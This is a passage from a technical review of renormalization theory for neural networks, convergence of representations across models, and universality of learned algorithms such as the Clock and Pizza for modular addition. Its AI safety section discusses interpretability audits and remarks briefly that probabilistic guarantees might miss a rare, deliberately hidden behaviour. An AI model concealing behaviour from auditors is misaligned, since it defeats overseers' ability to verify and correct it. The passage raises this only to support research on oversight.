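*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, 2024) applies Wilsonian renormalization to networks so wide that their features stay fixed during training. Before training, the outputs of such networks follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly normal across random seeds. A kernel gives the covariance between the outputs on any two inputs.

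The kernel also splits every function into modes, which are fixed patterns over the inputs, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each mode has an eigenvalue λₖ, the variance of that pattern's strength among untrained networks. After training on P examples, the average network has learned a fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/P)

of the target's kth mode. The ridge parameter σ² sets how much mismatch with the training data the method tolerates, as if the data contained noise of that variance. Modes with eigenvalues far below σ²/P are unlearnable.

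The renormalization step removes unlearnable modes, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. The network's output still contains random amounts of these patterns, which act on the remaining modes like extra noise in the data. When the modes are independent enough, averaging over one of them simply adds its variance to the ridge parameter:

new σ² = σ² + λₖ.

Suppose that σ² = 0.5 and P = 10, and that the kernel has one mode with an eigenvalue of 1, one with 0.1 and a thousand with 0.001. The network learns at most about 2% of each small mode, but together these modes raise the ridge parameter from 0.5 to 1.5. This lowers the learned fraction from 67% to 40% for the middle mode and from 95% to 87% for the largest. The procedure stops at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data determines how far to coarse-grain.

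The step changes the predicted learning curve. Suppose the eigenvalues and the target's squared modes both fall as k^(−(1+α)). With a fixed ridge parameter, the loss falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). If the data contain no noise, the ridge parameter comes entirely from the removed modes. The number of learnable modes then grows in proportion to P, and the loss falls as P^(−α). For α = 0.5, the loss falls as P^(−0.33) with a fixed ridge parameter and as P^(−0.5) without noise. Jefferson and colleagues present this derivation as a heuristic, but it agrees with a result that other theorists had derived by a different method.

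If the modes are not independent, the ridge parameter comes to depend on the input. The researchers tested this on a fifth-degree polynomial target, using a kernel that could express only a straight line and a parabola. The target has no overlap with either shape, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. The renormalized theory predicts a slight slope, and experiments with 100 data points showed one.

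### A calculation with a weak nonlinearity

The 2024 calculation removes modes but does not rescale what is left, so it cannot classify quantities as relevant or irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, added the rescaling. Their theory covers networks that meet four conditions:

1. The network is wide, and it trains by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise until the distribution of its outputs settles.
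2. The kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(−(1+α)) and the target's squared modes as k^(−(1+β)). Many real datasets roughly follow such power laws.
3. The network departs slightly from a Gaussian process. An extra term proportional to the fourth power of the error, with strength U, represents this departure. It can stand for the effects of finite width or for a change in the loss function.
4. The ridge parameter is large, so regularization is strong.

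The mode number k plays the role of scale, with high modes corresponding to fine detail in a magnet. The learnable modes are those up to about

k = (P/σ²)^(1/(1+α)).

With α = 0.2 and σ² = 4, a network can learn about 100 modes from 1,000 examples and about 56 from 500.

One coarse-graining step averages over, say, the upper half of the modes and then renumbers the rest so that they fill the original range. The theory is simplest when β = 1 + α. In that case, if α = 0.2, each such step multiplies P/σ² by 2.3, so P/σ² is a relevant quantity. The nonlinearity is relevant too, but its growth is harder to describe.

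The textbook treatment of a magnet assumes short-range interactions and a uniform material, so an interaction grows or shrinks by a single factor per step. In a network, the nonlinearity couples every mode to every other. The modes also form a discrete list, and a sum over many modes rescales differently from a single mode paired with itself. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the single factor with a range, which they call a scaling interval. In the example, one step multiplies the nonlinearity's contributions by factors between 2.6 and 5.3. All of them grow, so it still makes sense to call the nonlinearity relevant.

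The discreteness also makes the rule for each step depend on how much coarse-graining came before, so the theory has no fixed point of the type that governs three-dimensional magnets. The remaining fixed point is the Gaussian process.

Universality arises here for a different reason than in a magnet, where irrelevant details fade over many renormalization steps. The network's nonlinearity grows with each step, but more data makes more modes learnable, leaving fewer steps. When β = 1 + α, the nonlinearity's effective strength at the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes falls as 1/P. Networks with different weak nonlinearities therefore approach the same learning curve, that of the Gaussian process, as their training data grows.

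This is a weak form of universality because the exponents still depend on α and β, and therefore on the data and the architecture. If β is negative, meaning too much of the target lies in the high modes, the Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable.

Convergence can also be very slow. In the researchers' main example (α = 0.2, β = 0.3), the Gaussian loss falls as P^(−1/6) and the slowest correction as P^(−1/3), so the correction shrinks relative to the loss only as P^(−1/6). Making this ratio ten times smaller takes a million times as much data. The researchers therefore warn that real networks may deviate noticeably from the limit with any realistic amount of data.

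In simulations, the renormalized theory predicted the errors on individual modes better than the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction to it. The researchers also used it to relate systems of different sizes, adjusting the ridge parameter and nonlinearity of a model with 500 examples so that, in theory, it would match one with 1,000. The two models made the same average errors on the modes they shared. This worked only because regularization was so strong. The approximation used for strong regularization also makes training and test error identical, so it cannot describe overfitting. The researchers leave a comparison with real-world networks to later work.

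### Pruning as coarse-graining

*Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied renormalization to practical networks. A winning ticket is a sparse subnetwork that performs at least as well as the full network when trained on its own. To find one, researchers train a network, delete the weights closest to zero, usually reset the others to earlier values, train again, and repeat. A ticket found on one task often works on a related task.

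Redman and colleagues treat each round of pruning as a coarse-graining step, with weights in place of a magnet's interaction strengths and activations in place of its spins. They tracked each layer block's share of the total remaining weight magnitude. They call a block relevant if its share grows from round to round and irrelevant if it shrinks. They expect tickets to transfer between models with the same relevant blocks.

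They measured growth exponents for ResNet-50, an image classifier with four blocks, on two sets of small photographs:

| Task | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The signs agree, and other researchers had already found that tickets transfer between these tasks. But each row comes from a single experiment, and because the shares add up to 100%, a fall in one block's share always means a rise in another's.

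The pattern looked different in BERT, an older language model. On ten tasks, the exponents of every layer but the first were within 0.02 of zero, which the researchers took as a sign that BERT may be near a fixed point. A simpler reading is that pruning removed weight about evenly from those layers. The close agreement between tasks is also weak evidence because the pruning patterns for all ten came from the same pretrained model, according to a footnote in the paper.

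The paper's argument that pruning is a renormalization scheme relies on three formal conditions for a coarse-graining rule. The rule's weighting must be non-negative, sum to one, and respect the system's symmetries. These conditions are easy to meet, and by the same argument a rule that deleted the largest weights would qualify. In physics, the step must also preserve the system's large-scale behaviour, and the argument does not establish this for pruning. The researchers also tried to compute critical exponents, but they had too few seeds and too many free parameters to get reliable values.

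### How the three compare with physics

The checklist from the section on physics separates these cases:

| | Jefferson and colleagues | Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Redman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated class | Yes: very wide networks with fixed features | Yes: the four conditions above | Only after measuring the exponents |
| Stated quantity | Yes: ridge parameter and loss | Yes: loss against amount of data | Yes: share of weight per block |
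| Coarse-graining step | Partly: no rescaling | Yes | Partly: may not preserve behaviour |
| Reason details drop out | Yes: removed modes act as noise | Yes: more data leaves fewer steps | No: growth measured, not derived |
| Prediction for a new member | Partly: exponent from a heuristic | Partly: tested in simulations | Not tested: transfer already known |

The two theories that do best on the list cover the networks least like those used in practice. Both start from the lazy limit, and the 2025 theory allows only small departures from it. Pruning applies to any network, but so far it has provided a way to describe tickets without explaining why they transfer.

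### What AI safety researchers hope to gain

Large models have too many weights for an auditor to inspect each one. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope that renormalization will show which details an auditor can ignore. They want to guarantee that, given a coarse description of a model, no change confined to the irrelevant directions can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. An auditor could then check a manageable set of features and know how much harm the rest could do. If a family of models depended on the same few relevant quantities, one analysis might cover them all.

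Existing tools offer no such bound. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of features from a large dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary can split a feature for "scientist" into features for Einstein, Turing and others, which resembles a change of resolution. But the autoencoder provides no bound on how much the details it omits could affect the model's behaviour.

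The other hope is to find models, or stages of training, in which small changes have large effects, just as a weak stray magnetic field can strongly affect a magnet near its critical point. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that a sharp change in which features dominate as the scale varies could be a sign that a network is similarly sensitive. They add that gradual changes may matter just as much and are harder to detect.

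They write that there is "no fundamental reason" why the space of networks must have fixed points, and that it is unclear how close a network must be to one to count as a member of its universality class. They also don't know whether a network would stay in its class after further training or a change of hyperparameters. Even a coarse description of a network might need very many features. The 2025 calculation gives some support to the concern about fixed points, because the usual magnetic fixed point was missing even from a class of networks chosen to be easy to analyse.

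Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. An auditor who discarded such a quantity because it shrinks would make a serious error by leaving out a feature that matters.

The two calculations for wide networks average over random training sets. They describe the mean and spread of outputs, but they do not bound what one trained network will do on its worst input. Greenspan and colleagues regard a probabilistic bound as a reasonable goal and a strict one as the ideal, but a probabilistic bound might miss a rare, deliberately hidden behaviour.

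### What counts as scale in a network

Physicists use the distance between atoms in a magnet to decide which spins to group together. A neural network has no such obvious distance. One could measure how far apart pixels are in an image, or how similar the activations are that different inputs produce. In a transformer, attention lets a token draw directly on tokens far away in the text, so position is a poor guide to which tokens interact.

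Researchers have proposed several scales for coarse-graining, including the eigenvalues of kernel modes, the noise level in a diffusion model and the length of context in a language model. Greenspan and colleagues treat width as a setting that determines which regime a network is in, rather than as a scale, but *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post by members of the same group, listed width, depth and some property of the data as competing scales.

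A field theorist objected in a comment that the post did not name a regulator, which physicists use to cut off the part of a theory they do not trust. For example, they can justify cutting off high energies if their theory is valid only at low ones. The commenter asked what the equivalent was for interpretability and what would justify using it. The authors replied that physicists have a lot of freedom in choosing how to group spins on a lattice. They suggested the ratio of depth to width and a scale in the data as possible cutoffs, but said they did not yet know how the two fit together.

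Greenspan and colleagues suggest that a network may not need a uniquely correct scale, since in physics many ways of coarse-graining lead to the same large-scale theory. But physicists can choose freely largely because different procedures lead to the same fixed point. If networks lack fixed points, different choices could give different answers. The researchers accept that a badly chosen scale could produce a description too complicated to interpret. They propose testing candidate scales on artificial data with a known hierarchy, to see whether a method recovers it.

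Another commenter argued that nothing inside a network determines which details matter. A language model might wander off topic and then return, and whether the detour counts as noise depends on what the reader wanted. The 2026 agenda largely accepts this. Its method requires the researcher to first choose a behaviour and an error tolerance, and a feature is relevant or irrelevant only relative to that choice. This makes the problem well defined, but the guarantee covers only behaviours that someone thought to specify.

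The hardest question for the programme is whether a statistical theory could identify the specialized circuits in a trained network, since averaging might erase them. A reader raised it by imagining a tiger studied through chemical measurements taken at every point in its body. A statistical theory might describe the tiger's overall thermodynamics but fail to identify its organs. One of the post's authors answered with the example of a metal containing impurities. Physicists first work out a theory of the regular metal. To understand what happens near a particular impurity, they then treat the closest impurities one by one and average only over the distant ones. The author hoped to describe a network's behaviour in the same way, as a few specific circuits against an averaged background.

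The group expresses a similar hope in its research roadmap, *Opportunity Space: Renormalization for AI Safety* (2025). It acknowledges that nearly Gaussian theories fail for realistic networks in general, but expects them to hold locally, in certain contexts. To build such a local theory, interpretability researchers would first have to find the circuits, whereas the physicists in the metal example know where the impurities are and can therefore choose which to treat individually.

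## Whether different networks form the same representations

A renormalization theory would explain why networks that differ in detail resemble one another on a large scale. Other researchers have looked for such a resemblance directly, by comparing the internal activations of trained networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a statistical model of the world that produced the data, whatever the networks' architecture, training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and texts.

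Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the images.

### Measuring similarity

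Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so comparing activations one by one makes little sense. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents as similar. The simplest measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, we list the k inputs with the closest representations in each network, then calculate what share of the k neighbours appear in both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

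Suppose that two networks each represent six words as positions on a line:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | bus | train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

With k = 1, the networks disagree about two of the six words. The nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" in network 1 and "horse" in network 2, and the nearest neighbour of "bus" is "car" in one network and "train" in the other. The score is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours are the other two animals and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles, so the score is 1. This score shows only that both networks separate animals from vehicles. Unrelated networks would score k/(m − 1) on average, where m is the number of inputs. Here m is 6, so the average would be 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

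Huh and colleagues used k = 10. Their highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, so the two shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it tabulates the similarity between every pair of inputs, then calculates how strongly the two tables correlate. It therefore depends on how far apart inputs are as well as on which are neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that any such score also depends on the chosen inputs, because a representation is determined by both the network and the data it receives.

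### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more similar than they are.

Network width can affect centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations. Two unrelated sets of activations have a CKA above zero, and it grows with the number of directions in which the activations vary. If both networks have an effective dimension of 100, CKA on 1,024 randomly matched inputs averages 100/1,023, or about 0.10. If both have 400, it averages 0.39. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width.

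The other is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when there is nothing to find:

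1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and set a threshold c that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

Suppose a small language model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the large model now looks less similar to the vision model than the small one does.

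Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They called this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

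Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself might have removed the trend in CKA. The layers with the largest effective dimension mostly determine the threshold, even if the highest real score comes from other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the highest score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated the score at the middle or last layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. Two of these families had only three model sizes each, so the result reopens the question but doesn't settle it.

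Shi and colleagues' results also weaken the evidence for the trend that remained. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the correlation between model size and mutual nearest neighbours at the middle layer of one model family fell from 0.84 to −0.92.

### Coarse and fine agreement

In a set of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. If a small set contains only two cars, both models may match them with each other. When the set contains many cars, the vision model can match a car with one in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one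 about the same make of car.

When Koepke and colleagues let k grow to 1% of the set, the score stayed about the same. The two models agree on broad categories, as in the toy example with k = 2. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their closest neighbours in the larger sets. Shi and colleagues found that the score hardly changed as the set grew when the language models differed only in their random seed. The loss of fine agreement therefore mainly affects comparisons between images and text.

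Captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could account for the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer captions. Agreement improved as captions grew to about 100 to 250 words, then leveled off well below the agreement between two vision models. They also tested 55 language models, and the recent ones did not continue the original trend when ability was measured by reasoning tests.

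*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) raised a different objection. Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA covers the whole set of inputs and uses distances. Either difference could explain why only one trend survived calibration. To separate them, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Comparing which links two trees share covers the whole set but ignores distances. Both networks in the toy example have the tree cat–dog–horse–car–bus–train, so their trees agree completely even though two nearest neighbours differ.

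On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap survived calibration and rose with model size, much as mutual nearest neighbours did. You and colleagues then required distances to agree as well, by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its normalized lengths in the two networks. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ = 1 and 0.39 when τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some fall was inevitable, since a smaller τ lowers every imperfect match. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened. You and colleagues concluded that larger networks agree more on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on distances.

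Tree overlap is weaker evidence about the whole set than it appears to be, because it mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, these make up four of the five links, all but the one from "horse" to "car". Shi and colleagues found that they made up about 88% of the links that real vision and language models shared. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance, but it is unclear whether they agree more in larger models.

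### From similar representations to a single reality

Even complete agreement between networks would not show what their shared representations are about. Landau and Keren argue this in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone does not justify our preferred description, that the state represents dogs and the horse caused an error, because it is equally compatible with a state that represents "dog, or horse in bad light". Two networks could share this state, mistakes included, and get a perfect similarity score.

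Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does in the system, including how later parts of the network use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. Mechanistic interpretability could provide evidence of this. Without such evidence, they say, the measurements support only the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

This objection applies to the more ambitious reading of the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues also define the endpoint more modestly, as the statistics of which events occur together. Supporting this version does not require a theory of meaning, but it does require evidence that the networks share the statistics of the world rather than those of the internet, from which most of them learned.

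### A theory of two data points

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions. The argument depends heavily on the last reason, because networks can perform every task identically and still have different representations, as networks A and B in the first section do. None of the three reasons can be used to predict how similar two representations should be.

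van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, derived a quantitative answer for a simple case. They divide a network at some hidden layer into an encoder, which maps inputs to representations, and a decoder, which maps representations to outputs. They assume only that both maps are smooth and that the network is flexible enough for its architecture not to constrain them.

Take two inputs a distance Δx apart whose target outputs are Δy apart. If their representations start close together, smoothness makes both maps nearly linear between them. In one dimension, an encoder with slope a puts the representations aΔx apart, and a decoder with slope b puts the outputs abΔx apart. If gradient descent acts directly on the slopes, then up to a constant factor

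τₕ da/dt = bΔx(Δy − abΔx), τᵧ db/dt = aΔx(Δy − abΔx).

These are the equations of the two-weight network again, but with a separate learning speed for each slope. The constants τₕ and τᵧ contain everything the theory retains about the architecture. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b shows that τₕa² − τᵧb² stays constant. If both slopes start near zero, this quantity stays near zero, and training ends when abΔx = Δy. Solving for a gives

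(aΔx)² = √(τᵧ/τₕ) Δx Δy.

The left side is the squared distance between the two representations. The representations of inputs with the same target merge, however different the inputs are, and those of inputs with different targets move apart. If the initial weights are large, the final distance depends instead on the inputs and those random weights, as in lazy training.

van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 20 layers of 500 neurons on two data points, then repeated this with other architectures and nonlinear operations. For each network they fitted the two constants. The full theory, which replaces the slopes with matrices, then closely matched three curves over the course of training: the distance between the representations, the distance between the outputs, and a measure of how well the outputs lined up with their targets. After fitting the constants for one choice of Δx and Δy,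 they could also predict the final distance for other choices.

The theory fails in several situations:

- **Large initial weights.** If the representations start far apart, the linear approximation breaks down.
- **Small networks.** In the XOR task, which has four inputs and two possible outputs, the theory predicts that both pairs with equal targets merge. They did so in the 20-layer network, but only one pair merged in a two-layer network.
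- **Early layers.** In the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only in the second half.
- **Large datasets.** In a real dataset every point interacts with many others. For 100 handwritten digits, predicted and measured distances had a correlation of 0.70, which fell to 0.51 after leaving out pairs of the same digit.

If the formula held for every pair in a dataset, any two flexible networks with small initial weights would have the same distances up to one overall factor, and they would be identical even when measured by CKA. But applying the formula to all pairs at once can give distances that no arrangement of points could have, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets. Their theory also assumes that the architecture matters only through two constants, whereas a renormalization calculation would derive this.

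### When training and data determine the representation

Linear networks show why two training runs can learn the same function but produce different distances between hidden representations. As the section on solvable models showed, a component of strength 4 can end training with a = b = 2 or with a = 4 and b = 1. The hidden layer stretches distances along that component twice as much in the second case. Under gradient flow, the starting weights determine the amount of stretching, so more data doesn't change it.

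Shi and colleagues proved this for linear networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, then tested it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs agreed in the limit of infinite data. Adding weight decay, which favours a balanced solution, made the runs agree reliably from 4,096 examples onwards, as did starting from small weights. In nonlinear image classifiers, weight decay again produced agreement, but with enough images the neighbours matched across runs even without it, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

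The noise in ordinary training can have a similar effect to weight decay. According to Simon and colleagues, Ziyin and Chuang proved in 2025 that stochastic gradient descent makes the representations of deep linear networks converge. This is compatible with the result for gradient flow, because finite steps reduce the imbalance that gradient flow preserves.

Identifiability theorems state when the data and the training objective determine a representation, apart from simple changes such as a rotation. Huh and colleagues give one for contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the similarity between the representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

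ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If the sea and gulls each appear in 1% of observations and appear together in 0.2%, the value is ln 20, or about 3. Now suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that each image or caption comes from only one event. The probabilities are then the same for images and captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

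Real captions violate this condition because one image can have many captions and one caption can fit many images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the information shared by the two kinds of data to limit the agreement. Simon and colleagues cite similar theorems for supervised and other unsupervised training. These theorems also require that the data come from a suitable process and that training reach the global optimum, and nobody can verify either condition for a large model.

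The objective matters too. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealized model, two contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances but not the same distances. If one network learns a squared distance D, the other learns

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so a ratio of 4 shrinks to 2.2. Neighbours and spanning trees agree perfectly, but CKA does not.

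Gröger and colleagues reported this pattern, but the theorem probably doesn't explain their result. When Shi and colleagues compared real vision and language models, allowing for this kind of distortion removed almost none of the disagreement. The theorem also needs a great deal of data. In simulations, no pair of networks agreed on the full order of distances among eight inputs after 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion.

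In all these theorems, networks share representations because their data shares structure. As examples of such structure, Simon and colleagues note that many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and that both images and text are built from parts within parts. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and found that both this arrangement and the one language models learn from text roughly match how people perceive colours. If the data is the main cause, the networks that share a representation are those trained on data with the same statistics, and changing the data should change that representation.

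### Different generators, same picture

Different networks can also compute nearly the same function, like the image generators in the first section that turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures. In the 2024 experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, these generators were three diffusion models, two built on a convolutional network and one on a transformer. The noise is an input to the trained model, not the random seed used in training.

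Part of the explanation is that the data determines a single best answer to the task. A network minimizes the squared error by responding to a noisy picture with the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. But with a finite training set, following this rule exactly would only reproduce training pictures. Models that generate new pictures must therefore depart from the rule, and these three did so in nearly the same way. Simon and colleagues cite work that predicts the pictures accurately by assuming that the networks process small regions of an image and adapt to its geometry.

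This agreement is much closer than a neighbour score of 0.16, but it is between the models' outputs and doesn't show that they represent pictures alike. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which networks agreed in function but differed in their internal representations.

### Which findings carry over

If networks converge on the same representations, researchers could transfer findings from one model to another. Model stitching tests for convergence more directly than a similarity score does. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple fitted map. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the other network's representation. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment that successfully stitched a network trained to recognize objects to one trained to recognize scenes, and found that early layers were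 more interchangeable than later ones.

A researcher who has found the direction that encodes a feature in one model could use a map between that model's representations and another's to look for the feature in the second model. The result would still need testing, because a map can preserve performance on a task while losing a feature that the task doesn't require. If the two models agree only on which inputs are neighbours, the researcher could transfer a method that labels each input by its nearest neighbours, but not necessarily a direction.

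Convergence would not show that two models behave alike in rare situations. A type of input that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,024 test inputs. If it does appear, complete disagreement about its neighbours lowers the average score by only about 0.001. Behaviour also depends on what the later layers do with a representation, which these scores do not measure. A larger test set helps only if it includes the relevant cases, as networks A and C in the first section illustrate.

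## Whether networks trained on one task learn one algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network gets from its input to its answer, which similarity scores do not show. They study one network at a time and hope that what they find in one will recur in others. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of connected components that performs a recognizable part of the computation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that if the hypothesis is false, the field should study small networks less and build automated tools for interpreting large ones directly. The best-studied test case is modular addition.

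### The Clock and the Pizza

On a 12-hour dial, 8 + 6 = 2, because 14 is two hours past 12. Experiments usually replace 12 with a prime number, such as 59 or 113. The network receives two symbols and has to output the symbol for their sum. The input doesn't mark the symbols as numbers, so any numerical structure has to come from training.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 is now known as the Clock. For 8 + 6 it works as follows:

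1. Each number becomes an angle, at 30° per hour, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.
2. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Each candidate answer gets a score, the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 60°. The number 2 is at 60° and scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The network stores an angle A as a point on a circle, (cos A, sin A). Adding two angles therefore requires multiplying their coordinates, as in cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

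A lead of 0.13 over the neighbouring answers is small, and it would be far smaller with 113 numbers on the dial. Networks increase it by using several dials. On a dial with frequency 5, each hour spans 150° instead of 30°. The number 2 is then at 300° and again scores 1, but 1 and 3 now score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 5, the right answer has a total score of 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

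*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint usually lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

| Pair | Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
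|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 30° | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 3 and 11 | 2 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° lie on the same line. Numbers on opposite sides of the dial have their midpoint at the centre, where the algorithm can't tell one sum from another. In general, the Pizza's score for a candidate c at frequency k is

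|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p,

where p is the modulus. The Clock's score is the second factor alone. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed at a constant, so that it could only add the two inputs before the ReLU layer. They used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs. The responses should be identical for the Pizza, which starts by averaging the inputs. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score still varies among input pairs that are equally far apart. It should be low for the Pizza, whose score depends on that distance. The constant-attention network had a symmetricity of 99% and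 a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33% and 0.85 for the standard one.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. At a width of 128, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention. Far from the switching point, networks share an algorithm that an engineer could predict from the hyperparameters, but near it the random seed may affect which algorithm a network learns.

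This classification applies only to networks whose embeddings (the learned codes for the input symbols) form nearly perfect circles. Such networks made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Write A and B for the angles of the two inputs. A typical neuron in the first layer after attention receives a sum of two waves, cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′), where φ and φ′ are constants. If the two constants are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

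cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B).

Such a neuron depends only on the sum of the two points, which is the first thing the Pizza computes. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the input to neurons of one frequency, and the data formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They did find a torus in networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together.

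The analysis shows that the two networks feed the same kind of information into the ReLU layer. This alone does not explain why their final scores depend so differently on the distance between the inputs. The networks may differ only in later steps, in which case whether they share an algorithm depends on how much of the computation counts as the algorithm.

### Other group operations

Addition on a dial is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. It uses representations of a group (not the sense of the word used so far), which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The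 network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate representation, and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

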